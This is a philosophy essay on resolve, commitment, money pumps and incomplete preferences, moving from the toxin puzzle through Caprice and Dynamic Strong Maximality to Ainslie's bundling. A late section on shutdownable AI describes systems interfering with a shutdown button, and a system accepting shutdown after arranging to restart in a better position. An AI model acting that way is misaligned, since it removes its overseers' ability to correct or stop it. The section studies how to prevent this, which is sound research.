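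If caring about self-government can outweigh a beer, it might seem that it can also outweigh a day's illness. Bratman replies that a plan extends to when the agent looks back on it, so drinking the toxin would fit the intention formed at midnight but clash with the regret that follows. This reply depends on what the agent looks back on. He regrets the afternoon's choice if he considers it alone, but he has little to regret if he considers the whole arrangement, in which he got a million dollars for a day's illness.

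### Leaving the question closed

Richard Holton observes that temptation changes people's judgement as well as their desires. A smoker who lights up has often come to believe that one more cigarette is fine, so she can't rely on her judgement to stop her. Holton's solution, as Liberman (2016) explains in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, is a resolution made up of two intentions, one not to smoke and another not to reconsider the first. If the smoker never reopens the question, her judgement has no chance to shift.

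In *Rational Resolve* (2004), Holton argues that such a person doesn't act against her beliefs, because the change in belief remains only potential. He defines weakness of will as giving up an intention too readily, which a person can do even while acting on her current judgement. Keeping a resolution takes effort, and he thinks willpower is a skill or a separate faculty that people can strengthen with use and exhaust with overuse. A reviewer of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks what evidence could show that resisting temptation draws on a different power than other mental work does.

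His account fits the television viewer, who can stop by not asking herself whether to continue. Its implications for the toxin case are less clear. A person who never reopened the question of whether to drink might do so without acting against any new judgement. But he has no reason to leave the question closed, because nothing has distorted his judgement. In the afternoon he still thinks, as he did at midnight, that drinking achieves nothing. The self-torturer has a good reason to leave the question closed, but the device prompts him to reconsider it every week.

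Sarah Paul objects that someone who notices how good a glass of wine would be is already considering whether to drink it. Liberman develops this into an argument that the second intention, not to reconsider, can't protect the first. Whatever makes the cigarette attractive gives the smoker an apparent reason to smoke. That gives her an apparent reason to reconsider her intention not to smoke, and therefore an apparent reason to drop her intention not to reconsider. Liberman suggests replacing the second intention with a desire not to reconsider, which the smoker can have for a separate reason, such as wanting to be someone who carries out her plans.

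Bruxvoort doubts that this desire would survive when the desire not to smoke has given way. She adds that effective people don't keep every resolution. For example, an athlete who follows a training plan obsessively is likely to get injured or exhausted. In her view, the most rational way to resist temptation is to develop a character that isn't tempted, though that is little help to someone who is already tempted. Liberman's argument concerns how reasons appear to a rational agent, not the empirical question of whether people who make resolutions resist temptation more often than people who merely form intentions.

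### Judging the procedure instead of the act

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier reject the standard view more directly. They evaluate ways of making decisions over time, and count an act as rational if the best way leads to it. A person who always does what she prefers at the moment never gets the billionaire's million dollars, while one who keeps to plans she did well to adopt gets the money and is ill for a day. McClennen and Gauthier conclude that she is rationally required to drink.

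McClennen's resolute chooser carries out the plan that seemed best at the outset. Gauthier's condition is weaker. In a 1994 passage quoted in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (2022), Gauthier requires that keeping the commitment will make the agent's life go better than if she had made none. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma turns this into a comparison between how well the agent would have done without the commitment and how well she will do if she keeps it. If the second is worse, she is free to follow her preferences.

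Suppose a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000. If the person hadn't intended to drink, he would have gained nothing. Drinking leaves him $990,000 ahead, so by Gauthier's test he should drink. The test doesn't compare drinking with refusing, which would leave him with the full million.

For the television viewer, the result depends on what she would have done without her resolution. When she is tempted, she values one episode at 6. If she would have left the show off, as a sophisticated viewer does, she compares 6 with 1 and should stop. Thoma assumes this when she applies the test. If the viewer would have watched two episodes, she compares 6 with 9 and is free to continue.

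Ann is in the same position if, without a resolution, she would have drunk two beers. At dinner she prefers two beers to one, so Gauthier's test permits the second. The test supports a resolution only if the resolution has already brought the later self something that self values. Bratman and Gauthier therefore disagree about Ann as well as about the toxin. Thoma notes that Gauthier extended his account to cases of temptation in 1996 but expressed some scepticism about the extension in 1997.

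The self-torturer's plan to stop at 200 passes the test. Without a plan he would have gone to 1000, or to 97 if he used foresight, and he prefers 200 to either. But a plan to stop at 150 or 250 would pass too. McClennen's rule has a related problem, because it requires the best plan and there isn't one. For every setting below 1000, the next one is better, and 1000 is worse than 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreou argued in 2023 that instrumental rationality has to respect how people appraise outcomes as well as which ones they prefer. Someone whose preferences form a loop can still find some outcomes acceptable and others unacceptable. The self-torturer could then choose any acceptable setting and keep to it.

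According to the encyclopedia, there is wide agreement that the self-torturer should stop, but not that anyone should drink the toxin. Many philosophers see Gauthier's and McClennen's conclusion about the toxin as a reason to reject their theories. Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that an act doesn't become rational just because it was rational to intend it. Fumagalli (2021), in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*, rejects the charge that standard rational choice theory defeats itself by leading people who follow it to satisfy their preferences less well.

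An example from Derek Parfit supports these critics. A robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe. Moe takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and he begs the robber to go ahead, which makes the threat useless. Moe was rational to take the drug, but what he says under its influence is still irrational. Similarly, it could be useful to be the kind of person who drinks the toxin, even though drinking it is irrational. Gauthier's agent, unlike Moe, reasons his way to the act, but the critics deny that his reasoning is sound.

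### When the agent may change course

The four accounts leave the agent different amounts of freedom. Suppose Anna resolved on Monday to study on Saturday. If she wakes with a fever, she can stay in bed under all four. They differ on whether she can go to the lake if she has learned nothing new and just wants to go.

| Account | The agent may drop the plan if | Anna | The toxin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
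| Bratman | She would not regret it at the plan's end | Studies, if she would regret the lake | Refuses |
| Holton | She has a good reason apart from the temptation she resolved against | Studies without reopening the question | Unclear |
| McClennen | Something happens that the plan didn't cover | Studies | Drinks |
| Gauthier | Keeping it is worse than never having made it | May go, if she would have gone without the resolution | Drinks |

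Bratman's later view leaves Anna more freedom than the table shows, because she can also drop the plan if something matters more to her than governing her life over time. Holton's rule leaves her some room for interpretation. If she resolved to study even when tired, tiredness is no reason to stop, but exhaustion after a night in hospital with a friend may be.

McClennen's and Gauthier's rules differ when a plan covers a risk that then turns out badly. Suppose the million is worth 100 units and the day's illness −1, but one vial in ten causes an illness worth −150. The agent learns in the afternoon which kind of vial he has, and the billionaire pays only if he intends at midnight to drink either kind. The plan to drink whatever happens is worth 100 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 150 = 84.1. McClennen's resolute chooser can adopt it, but one time in ten he has to drink the bad vial. Gauthier's agent would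 refuse the bad vial, because drinking it would leave him at −50, worse than if he had never made the plan. He can foresee this at midnight, so he can't form the intention. His freedom to refuse a bad vial therefore leaves him with nothing, while the resolute chooser gets 84.1 units on average.

Verbeek argues that whether an agent may reconsider a decision depends on why the agent made it early. In his version of the story, Ulysses is walking home to have dinner with Penelope and will pass a bar called the Sirens, where his friends will call him in. He expects to prefer the bar when he gets there, and he decides in advance to go home because he doesn't trust the judgement he will make at the door. Verbeek compares him with Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls disgusting but has noticed that older boys don't. Mark shouldn't resolve to avoid girls for life, because although he expects his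 preferences to change, he has no reason to think that his later judgement will be worse. The comparison implies that an earlier decision has authority only if the later judgement is less reliable.

### Is resolve redundant or irrational?

Thoma argues that resolve cannot do what its defenders want. McClennen and Gauthier say that the best way of deciding sometimes includes resisting temptation, but "best" has to mean best by some standard. If the standard is the agent's preferences, it changes during the temptation. Before the break, the viewer prefers a procedure that stops her after one episode, but after the episode she prefers one that lets her watch two, so neither procedure is best by her preferences at both times.

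Defenders could reply that a person's preferences under temptation misrepresent what she really values. Thoma thinks this doesn't help. If what she really values also changes, the same problem returns. If it stays the same and favours stopping after one episode, then stopping is rational for that reason, and an argument from resolve adds nothing except in a special case. Thoma finds it plausible that what a person really values stays the same in many cases of temptation, which would make those cases much less puzzling.

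Thoma's objection doesn't apply to the toxin case, because the person's preferences never change. A plan to drink gets him more of what he wants, whether judged by his preferences at midnight or by those in the afternoon. Gauthier's argument therefore avoids her objection in the case where his conclusion is hardest to accept. The self-torturer's preferences don't change either, but they form a loop, so no procedure is best by them.

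Resolve could still be useful if a person's values stay the same but she can't see clearly which option fits them. The viewer on her sofa may misjudge how bad the second episode will be for her, and her earlier decision reflects a judgement she made under better conditions. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) develops a related idea. A smoker who now thinks she should have one last cigarette disagrees with her own earlier judgement, and she can take that disagreement seriously, much as she might take a disagreement with someone else.

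Bratman raises two problems for this kind of reasoning. At the moment of temptation, the smoker thinks her earlier judgement was mistaken, so she may see no reason to revise her current judgement towards it. And if her reason to resist comes from the earlier judgement, she should have the same reason whether or not she made a resolution. The first problem seems less serious for a smoker who has repeatedly smoked what she meant to be her last cigarette, because she has good evidence about which of her judgements to trust. The second is harder to avoid, and it suggests that resolve often reminds the agent of reasons she already had.

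### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, criticizes resolve because people use it to defend preferences that he considers irrational. He imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each exchange, so after three exchanges she has her first offer back and is $60 poorer. This is a money pump, a series of trades that each fit the agent's preferences but together leave the agent worse off by its own standards.

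A resolute academic could plan to refuse every exchange and keep her $60. Gustafsson replies that this stops sounding plausible once someone explains how resolve works. He finds six explanations in the literature and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments.

The simplest account of how resolve works, which Gustafsson traces to Gauthier, is that the agent acts against her own preferences. Gustafsson objects that these preferences already include everything she cares about. Keeping the plan may be better than never having made it, but never having made it is no longer an option. She can now only keep the plan or depart from it, and she prefers to depart.

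McClennen suggested that adopting a plan could change the agent's preferences. Gustafsson answers that if the agent has to replace her preferences to avoid losing money, the original ones still look irrational, which is what the money pump was meant to show. Others have suggested that adopting a plan removes the ability to deviate from it, but people can clearly break their plans. Scott Shapiro held that a genuine decision makes the alternative unavailable. Verbeek similarly objects that anyone could then cure weakness of will just by deciding. Gustafsson adds that changing one's preferences or abilities is an extra option, missing from the original problem. If that option cost enough, the agent would reject it and face the same trades as before.

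The agent might also have a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson thinks this would already be one of her overall preferences. She could then count "stopping as planned" as a different outcome from merely stopping, and keep to the plan without acting against any preference. He objects that a rational person wouldn't care about a plan for its own sake. Her reasons for making the plan may still matter, but the fact that she made it is no more relevant than money she has already lost. Gustafsson acknowledges that this restricts what people may rationally care about, not just how their preferences fit together.

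The sixth version requires the agent to keep to a plan unless she prefers to drop it. This requirement matters mainly when she can't rank her options.

Gustafsson's argument is strongest against using resolve to defend preference loops. He would blame the loop for the self-torturer's trouble, and a plan to stop at 200 doesn't remove the loop. The argument is weaker against Bratman's later view. The television viewer isn't trying to defend her wish for a second episode, so she can welcome a plan that changes it. Bratman also agrees that a mere wish for one's past and present attitudes to match would not be enough to justify resolve. He thinks governing one's own life over time is worth wanting. If he is right, a viewer who cares about it can stop after one episode without valuing the plan for its own sake.

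### Long projects without a plan

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) argue that resolve matters less than all these accounts assume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they trace the self-torturer's problem to a vague goal. He wants to avoid extreme pain, but no single step up the dial determines whether he avoids it. Writing a good book is similar. It takes many hours of work, no particular hour is essential, and the writer would often prefer to do something else. If she always acted on that preference, she would never finish.

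Suppose someone takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web. No single second of browsing will stop her from finishing, but if she keeps browsing, she will eventually run out of time. On the standard view, she should always do what is best at the moment, so she should never stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman think that, for the sake of the memo, she may at any moment do something other than what is best at that moment. Rationality requires her to use this permission often enough to finish. She doesn't need to decide in advance when to stop, or to keep to a time she has chosen.

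The self-torturer could therefore stop at 180 or 230 without having planned either. This leaves him more freedom than any of the four accounts that rely on plans, because he only has to stop somewhere acceptable. But the permissions don't specify when he should stop. A person can keep browsing without making a mistake at any given second, and notice too late that she has used up the time. If she had planned a stopping point, she would at least have had a warning. The idea also seems less useful for the television viewer, whose goal of watching one episode is already precise.

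A person may also abandon a plan without noticing. In *How Temptation Works*, Schwenkler describes deciding one morning to finish a section of a paper before his noon class. He gets coffee, reads a chapter, deletes a paragraph, asks a colleague for advice and reformats his bibliography. By about twenty minutes before class, he has added one paragraph and a footnote. Each break seems compatible with his decision, and he never reconsiders it, so Holton's advice not to reopen the question would not have helped him.

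Schwenkler argues that Bratman and Holton overlook this kind of temptation because they concentrate on decisions that settle exactly what the agent has to do, such as having only one beer. A decision to finish the section this morning, however, leaves open how many breaks are too many. He thinks resisting such temptation takes what ancient philosophers called practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a decision requires in a given situation. He could also have made a more precise plan, such as not leaving his desk before eleven. He would have noticed as soon as he broke that plan, but keeping to it would have ruled out a conversation with his colleague that might have improved the paper.

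## Leaving a conflict unresolved

Commitment devices and resolve both make an agent act on one ranking of the options, but an agent may have no ranking to act on. Broome discusses the story of Abraham in *Are intentions reasons?* (2001). God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Obeying would show submission to God, and refusing would save Isaac's life. Broome assumes that nobody can weigh these values against each other, so neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

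As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Abraham can then make two reasonable choices and end up with an outcome worse than one he passed up, even though he learns nothing new on the way and his preferences don't change. He may set out, since obeying is no worse than refusing. At the foot of the mountain he may turn back, since saving Isaac is still no worse than obeying. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because by then he has damaged the trust between him and Isaac.

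### Gaps and ties

The encyclopedia also describes Kay, whose preferences are incomplete because she can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. She prefers seven days at the beach to six, but she can't rank seven days against the course either. So she doesn't consider the six-day holiday and the course equally good, since the extra day would then make her prefer the beach.

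Kay has a gap in her preferences because she has compared the two options and found neither a ranking nor a tie. Someone who hasn't compared them yet doesn't have a gap in this sense. Gustafsson points out that a calculator doesn't store every sum but works out the answer when asked. Likewise, an agent with complete preferences only has to reach a ranking or a tie when it makes the comparison. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, lists several ways a gap can arise. The goods may be too different, the agent may have poor insight into her own preferences, or her probability estimates may be too vague to settle the matter.

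### Two money pumps

A is the six-day holiday, A− is a five-day holiday, A+ is a seven-day holiday, and B is the painting course. Kay has no preference between B and any of the three holidays.

In the first money pump, she holds A and can swap it for B, then B for A−. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they leave her with one less day at the beach. If she tosses a coin whenever she has no preference, she has a one-in-four chance of ending up with five days. Abraham's case has the same structure, with staying at home as A, the sacrifice as B and turning back as A−.

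In the second money pump, she can swap A for B, and then B for A+. If she keeps the six days (A) because the course (B) is no better, she misses the seventh day that A+ would have given her.

These pumps are weaker than the one that cost the academic $60, because her preferences required every exchange, while Kay's only permit them. Gustafsson calls such pumps non-forcing and notes that they are poor schemes for an exploiter, who may end up only swapping a course for a holiday. But an agent that wants to be sure of avoiding the loss still needs a rule for choosing when its preferences don't determine which option to take.

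### Letting past options count

One simple rule is to trade only for something you prefer to what you have. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, once thought this rule made incomplete preferences harmless. He retracted the claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell. The rule protects Kay from the first pump, because she never gives up A for B, but in the second pump it leaves her with six days when she could have had seven.

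The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a different rule, which he named Caprice after a similar rule by Brian Weatherson. An agent following it avoids any series of trades that leads to something worse than another available series would, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Kay therefore must not take A− after turning down A. If she can see that B leads to A+, she must not keep A.

| Rule | First pump (A, B, A−) | Second pump (A, B, A+) |
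| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept any trade that isn't a loss | May end with A− | May keep A |
| Trade only for an improvement | Keeps A | Keeps A |
| Caprice | A or B | B or A+ |

Thornley argues that this restriction has no drawback, because it never requires an agent to act against a preference. Suppose an agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. It prefers X to Y, so the rule forbids Y and leaves Z. This would go against the agent's preferences if it preferred Y to Z. But then, assuming its preferences are transitive, it would also prefer X to Z, so both remaining options would be worse than X. An agent that looked ahead would have taken X.

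Sami Petersen developed a more formal rule in 2023, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Of the plans still open to it, the agent discards any that it likes less than another open plan, along with any that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It also discards a plan if it could earlier have chosen one that it strictly preferred. It may follow any plan that remains.

Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain that it could have foreseen. The result holds for naive planners, who reconsider at every step, if they know the whole decision tree. It also holds for them under uncertainty if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. For sophisticated planners, who reason back from the last decision, it holds without that condition. They need more than ordinary backward induction, which compares only the options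 at each point and can miss something better elsewhere in the tree. The proofs assume that preferences between plans stay the same over time. They allow some failures of transitivity, but no loop that contains a strict preference.

Caprice is harder to accept in Abraham's case than when only a day at the beach is at stake. Once he has set out, he has passed up the option of staying at home, which was better than turning back. The rule therefore forbids him to turn back and requires him to kill Isaac. This doesn't go against his preferences, since he has none between turning back and killing Isaac, and he could have foreseen it before he left. But leaving the conflict unresolved kept both options open only until he set out.

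### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson thinks rational agents have no gaps in their preferences, and constructs a money pump meant to force a loss on anyone who has them. Suppose Kay knows she will receive up to four offers for her six-day holiday. Once she accepts one, the offers stop.

| Offer | In exchange for six days at the beach | If Kay gets this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Five days | She accepts |
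| 2 | Four days | She may accept or refuse |
| 3 | The painting course | She accepts |
| 4 | The course, one day shorter | She may accept or refuse |

The argument works backwards from the fourth offer, where she can't rank the shortened course against six days at the beach, so she may take either. At the third offer, she can have the full course. Refusing it may leave her with the shortened course, which is worse, and can't get her anything she prefers. Gustafsson argues that she should be cautious and accept. The second offer is therefore a choice between four days and the full course, and she may take either. At the first offer, refusing may leave her with four days and can't get her anything she prefers to five. So she accepts five days, although she could have kept six by refusing every offer.

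If Kay follows Caprice, she has nothing to guard against at the third offer, because she won't take the shortened course after turning down the full one. She can refuse all four offers and keep her six days.

Gustafsson rejects this escape for much the same reason he rejects resolve. When the fourth offer comes, the full course is gone, so he thinks it should no longer affect Kay's choice. He also thinks she should be cautious at the third offer even if she is certain she would refuse the fourth, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will actually do later. It seems odd to require precautions against something she knows she won't do. His argument raises a real question about why she should treat the shortened course as off limits, but it concerns what rationality requires. An agent that reliably follows Caprice keeps the holiday whether or not rationality requires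 it to.

Much else depends on the dispute, because Gustafsson's arguments for several other principles of expected utility theory assume completeness.

### Fifty dollars in a box

Bradley offers an answer to Gustafsson's question, using a puzzle he credits to Brian Hedden. One box contains tickets for a safari and another for a scuba-diving holiday. You can't rank the two holidays, and adding $50 to either wouldn't change that. On Monday you put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you choose which box to take.

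Suppose you put the $50 in the box with the safari tickets on Monday. On Tuesday you have no preference between a safari with $50 and scuba diving without it, so it seems you may take the scuba box. But you could have had scuba diving with $50 if you had put the money in that box instead.

Bradley thinks the puzzle shows that three plausible claims can't all be true:

- Preferences can be incomplete.
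- An option is permissible if you prefer no other available option to it.
- Taking the box without the money is impermissible.

Hedden seems to give up the last claim, and the philosophers Martin Peterson and Adam Elga give up the first. Bradley gives up the second. In his view, preferences rule out some options but don't determine how to pick among the rest. Some ways of picking are more rational than others, and an agent should pick so that its choices fit together over time.

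To explain how the trouble arises, Bradley imagines that an undecided person contains several advisers, each with a complete ranking. On Monday they all agree that scuba diving without the money shouldn't be the final result, since scuba diving with the money is better. But they disagree about where to put the $50. If it goes in with the safari tickets, then on Tuesday some of the advisers who wanted it in the other box still recommend the scuba holiday as the best they can get, even though every adviser rejected that result on Monday.

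Bradley compares Monday's choice to an assertion. Someone who asserts a claim is committed to what follows from it, even if she has never worked out what that is. Similarly, putting the money in the safari box commits you to taking that box, whether or not you planned to. He doesn't claim that this commitment is a strong reason. But you have to pick something on Tuesday, and a policy of honouring such commitments keeps you from giving up free money.

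Broome, who takes a related view of intentions, argues that people can't create reasons for themselves just by deciding, since a decision could then justify an act that nothing justified before. Intentions instead bind people through requirements of consistency. Abraham's decision to set out therefore gives him no new reason to kill Isaac.

Bradley's version also leaves Abraham more freedom than Caprice does. Bradley allows that a commitment might weaken over time, or give way to a change of heart when the clash of values is serious enough, so Abraham could turn back. But an agent that allows itself such changes of heart can no longer be sure of avoiding the worse outcome.

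### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

All of this assumes that the agent keeps the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell argue that it will often do better by its own standards if it commits in advance to more complete preferences. In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza. Strangers offer to exchange it for one with a randomly chosen topping, and either friend can veto the exchange.

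| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David, as a pair, prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no shared preference between anchovy and either of the two. John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. Some mushroom pizzas would then become anchovy, and some anchovy pizzas would become pepperoni.

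The contract has to balance these two flows. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then receives one offer, which is anchovy a quarter of the time and pepperoni otherwise.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No contract | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% | 2.375 | 1.875 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
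| David gives up his with probability ⅓ | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |

David would refuse the simple contract because he would lose too much anchovy. In the last row, a random draw decides whether he keeps his veto. They get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni instead of mushroom, so both are better off.

Wentworth and Lorell extend this to any agent that prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either. They call such preferences strongly incomplete. They argue that a suitable random commitment can always shift some probability from the worse option to the better one while leaving the third unchanged. If an agent's preferences contain no such trio, its options fall into groups that it can rank from worst to best, and a utility function can represent its choices. On this argument, an agent that can bind itself will tend to become a utility maximiser.

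This is an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof, and it has several acknowledged weak points. David and John must expect the same offers, or they may not find odds that suit both. If they can learn more about future offers, they may need to commit to a policy that responds to the news. The contract also brings no gain if one of the exchanges can never happen. Finally, the friends consider future trades when they sign the contract, but when they trade, they judge each exchange only by the pizza it brings.

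### Thornley's replies

Thornley argues that the friends lose out because they veto every exchange that isn't an immediate improvement for both of them. An agent that follows Caprice and foresees a move from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni will make the first exchange without a contract. A short-sighted agent doesn't see what it is missing, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares it to someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

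The argument does apply when somebody far-sighted, such as a designer, sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Even then, Thornley argues, completing the preferences may not make a dominated result less likely, meaning one that is worse than another the agent could have reached. Suppose the agent will choose between A and B, between which it has a gap. In one situation, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+. In another, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+. The designer considers the two equally likely, and the agent chooses A with probability p. It gets a dominated result if it chooses A in the first situation or B in the second. The chance of this is

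0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is, so committing the agent to always choose A, or always choose B, achieves nothing. If the first situation has a probability of 0.6, always choosing B lowers the chance of a dominated result to 0.4. But it also means that the agent never ends up with A or B+, which the designer may not want. To get below 0.4, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can use Caprice.

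The example is less damaging to Wentworth and Lorell than it looks, because it considers only the first choice. Suppose the agent tosses a coin between A and B and keeps the result, ending up with each half of the time. If the designer commits it to accept A+ or B+ whenever offered, it ends up with A, B, A+ and B+ a quarter of the time each. The chance of a dominated result is still one half, but the agent does better overall because half of its A results have become A+ and half of its B results have become B+. Commitment can therefore help a short-sighted agent even in Thornley's own case. But he points out that it can also help a short-sighted agent with complete preferences, so the benefit isn't specific to filling gaps in preferences.

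### When the agent doesn't know which trades will come

Wentworth replied that foresight isn't enough, because Caprice requires the agent to know which trades it will be able to make. When the friends decide whether to exchange mushroom for anchovy, they don't know if anyone will offer pepperoni later. Wentworth suspects that rules like Caprice work mainly because philosophers test them on small decision trees, in which most trades have no chance of happening.

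Thornley answers that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose Kay can swap her six days for the painting course, and there is a 50% chance that she can later swap the course for seven days. If she would take the later offer, the first swap gives her an even chance of ending up with seven days or the course. If she prefers this lottery to six days, she should swap. If she has no preference between them, Thornley thinks she may do either.

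If an agent has gaps in her preferences, a rule of preferring whatever is sometimes better and never worse makes her preferences run in a loop. The argument that Kay should always swap relies on this rule. If the later offer comes, she gets seven days, which is better than six. If it doesn't, she gets the course, which is no worse than six days.

| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The course | The course |
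| 2 | A shorter course | Seven days at the beach |
| 3 | Six days at the beach | Six days at the beach |
| 4 | Five days at the beach | A longer course |

Ticket 1 is better than ticket 2 on heads, ticket 2 is better than ticket 3 on tails, ticket 3 is better than ticket 4 on heads, and ticket 4 is better than ticket 1 on tails. In each pair, she can't rank the two tickets if the coin lands the other way. Under the proposed rule, she would prefer each ticket to the next and the last to the first, which would expose her to the academic's money pump.

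The rule would also give small chances too much influence. Kay would have to give up the beach for the course even if the later offer of an extra day had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming. Thornley's answer therefore seems right for a single choice like hers. The pizza contract is different, because it leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and only replaces mushroom with pepperoni. A far-sighted agent that compares whole policies at the outset should adopt that policy itself.

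### Acting as if the gap were closed

An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid losses by choosing a plan at the start and never later choosing an option worse than one it turned down. Wentworth objects that the agent then behaves as though its preferences were complete. On this view, it filled the gaps in its preferences when it chose the plan.

Petersen replies that a choice doesn't reveal a preference if the agent could just as well have chosen otherwise. If a mule that can't rank hay against water starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it may go to the water next time. Treating the agent as indifferent also leads to wrong predictions. Suppose Kay might choose either seven days at the beach or the course. If she were indifferent, she would certainly choose a slightly longer course over the seven days at the beach. Because she instead has a gap in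 her preferences, she may still choose the beach.

Each view is right about a different question. We can find a utility function that fits any single series of choices after the fact, but it may not predict what the same agent would do if it started again. Gaps in the agent's preferences therefore matter more to someone who wants to know how it would choose across many separate situations than to someone who has to live with the one plan it adopted.

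Unexpected options can restrict the agent further. Suppose Kay chooses the course over seven days, and someone then unexpectedly offers her six days in exchange for it. She still can't rank six days against the course, but the rule forbids her to accept because she could have had seven. But Petersen proves that if the agent can divide its options into classes, so that it can rank everything within a class and nothing across classes, its choice between the best options of different classes always remains open.

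Kay's preferences probably don't divide into separate classes. If she would prefer a whole summer at the beach to the painting course, the summer is comparable with both the course and the six-day holiday, although she can't compare those two with each other. Petersen's guarantee doesn't cover her then. It suits preferences that someone has designed to have separate classes.

### AI systems that accept shutdown

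Thornley has proposed designing AI systems with incomplete preferences. A system with complete preferences will usually prefer to shut down later or sooner, which gives it a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. He suggests giving a system preferences only between courses of action that end in shutdown at the same time. It would then try to do well for any given shutdown time, but wouldn't give anything up to hasten or delay shutdown.

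If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a capable system might fill the gaps in its preferences and lose the property that made it safe. Another worry parallels the second money pump. A system that plans ahead might let itself be switched off after arranging to restart later in a better position, just as Kay gives up six days for the course to get seven. Petersen accepts that incomplete preferences and his rule are not enough to stop a system from interfering with the button. Thornley's proposal adds conditions on how the system chooses under uncertainty, but in 2023 Petersen had not yet worked out how they would combine with his rule.

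In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to choose at random between shorter and longer runs while performing well in each. In 2025 Thornley proved that if a system has preferences only between runs of the same length and meets some further conditions, it will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

It is less clear whether a system that could change its own preferences would keep its gaps. Agents usually have a reason to protect a preference, because without it they would make choices they now consider worse. A gap gives them no such reason. If Kay came to prefer the beach to the course, she would choose the beach, and she doesn't now consider that choice a mistake. Thornley called this a serious limitation of his original proposal. He suggested training the system to value keeping its current pattern of preferences, but didn't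 want to rely on that.

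## Making deals with one's future self

An agent that has no commitment device and doubts its own resolve may still keep to a plan if it will face the same choice many times. Its choice today may affect its next one, which gives it a reason to be patient that today's reward alone doesn't provide. The psychiatrist George Ainslie built a theory of willpower on this idea.

The agent with β = ½ would rather have 6 now than 10 tomorrow. But if it will face this choice twice and do the same thing both times, it prefers to wait. Taking the 6 twice is worth 6 + ½ × 6 = 9, while waiting twice is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10. Waiting loses 1 in the first round, because the 10 counts for only 5, but gains 2 in the second, where both rewards are still in the future and count for 3 and 5.

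Ainslie and Monterosso explain in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* that grouping choices like this, called bundling, also works with smoother discount curves. Suppose the agent divides each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives, and the choice returns every two days. Over three rounds, taking the 6s totals 9.20 and waiting totals 9.17, so the agent still takes the 6s. Over four rounds, the totals are 10.06 and 10.42, so it waits. Bundling makes no difference to an agent that discounts exponentially, because each further round raises both totals in the same proportion.

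### Why today's choice might affect the next one

The agent would do even better to take the 6 today and wait next time, which is worth 6 + 5 = 11. But next time it will again want to take the immediate reward and put off waiting, so it never waits. Bundling therefore works only if something links today's choice to the later ones.

Ainslie and Monterosso argue that people are unsure what they will do later, and that their best guide is what they do in a similar situation now. A dieter who eats a snack today has to expect to eat more later. She therefore treats today's snack as a test case, and by refusing it she protects her hope of losing weight. A personal rule is one that someone keeps because breaking it today would make her trust her later choices less. Ainslie and Monterosso compare her successive selves to the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains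 by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. Although a later self can't punish an earlier one for acting selfishly, it can respond by no longer cooperating.

Ainslie and Monterosso give the example of a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. If an angel told her that she would smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she did, refusing would be pointless. If the angel told her that she would never smoke again after today, one more cigarette would be harmless. Refusing seems worth the effort only if her future is not yet settled, and they conclude that today's cigarette matters as a precedent. The example shows that her future has to be unsettled for refusing to make sense, but it doesn't show that today's choice helps to settle it.

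Bratman objects that a smoker's choice today may only be evidence of what she will do later. Suppose some people have a trait that makes them refuse today's cigarette and also makes them quit. Refusing would then be evidence that she has the trait, but it wouldn't give her the trait, so it wouldn't help her quit.

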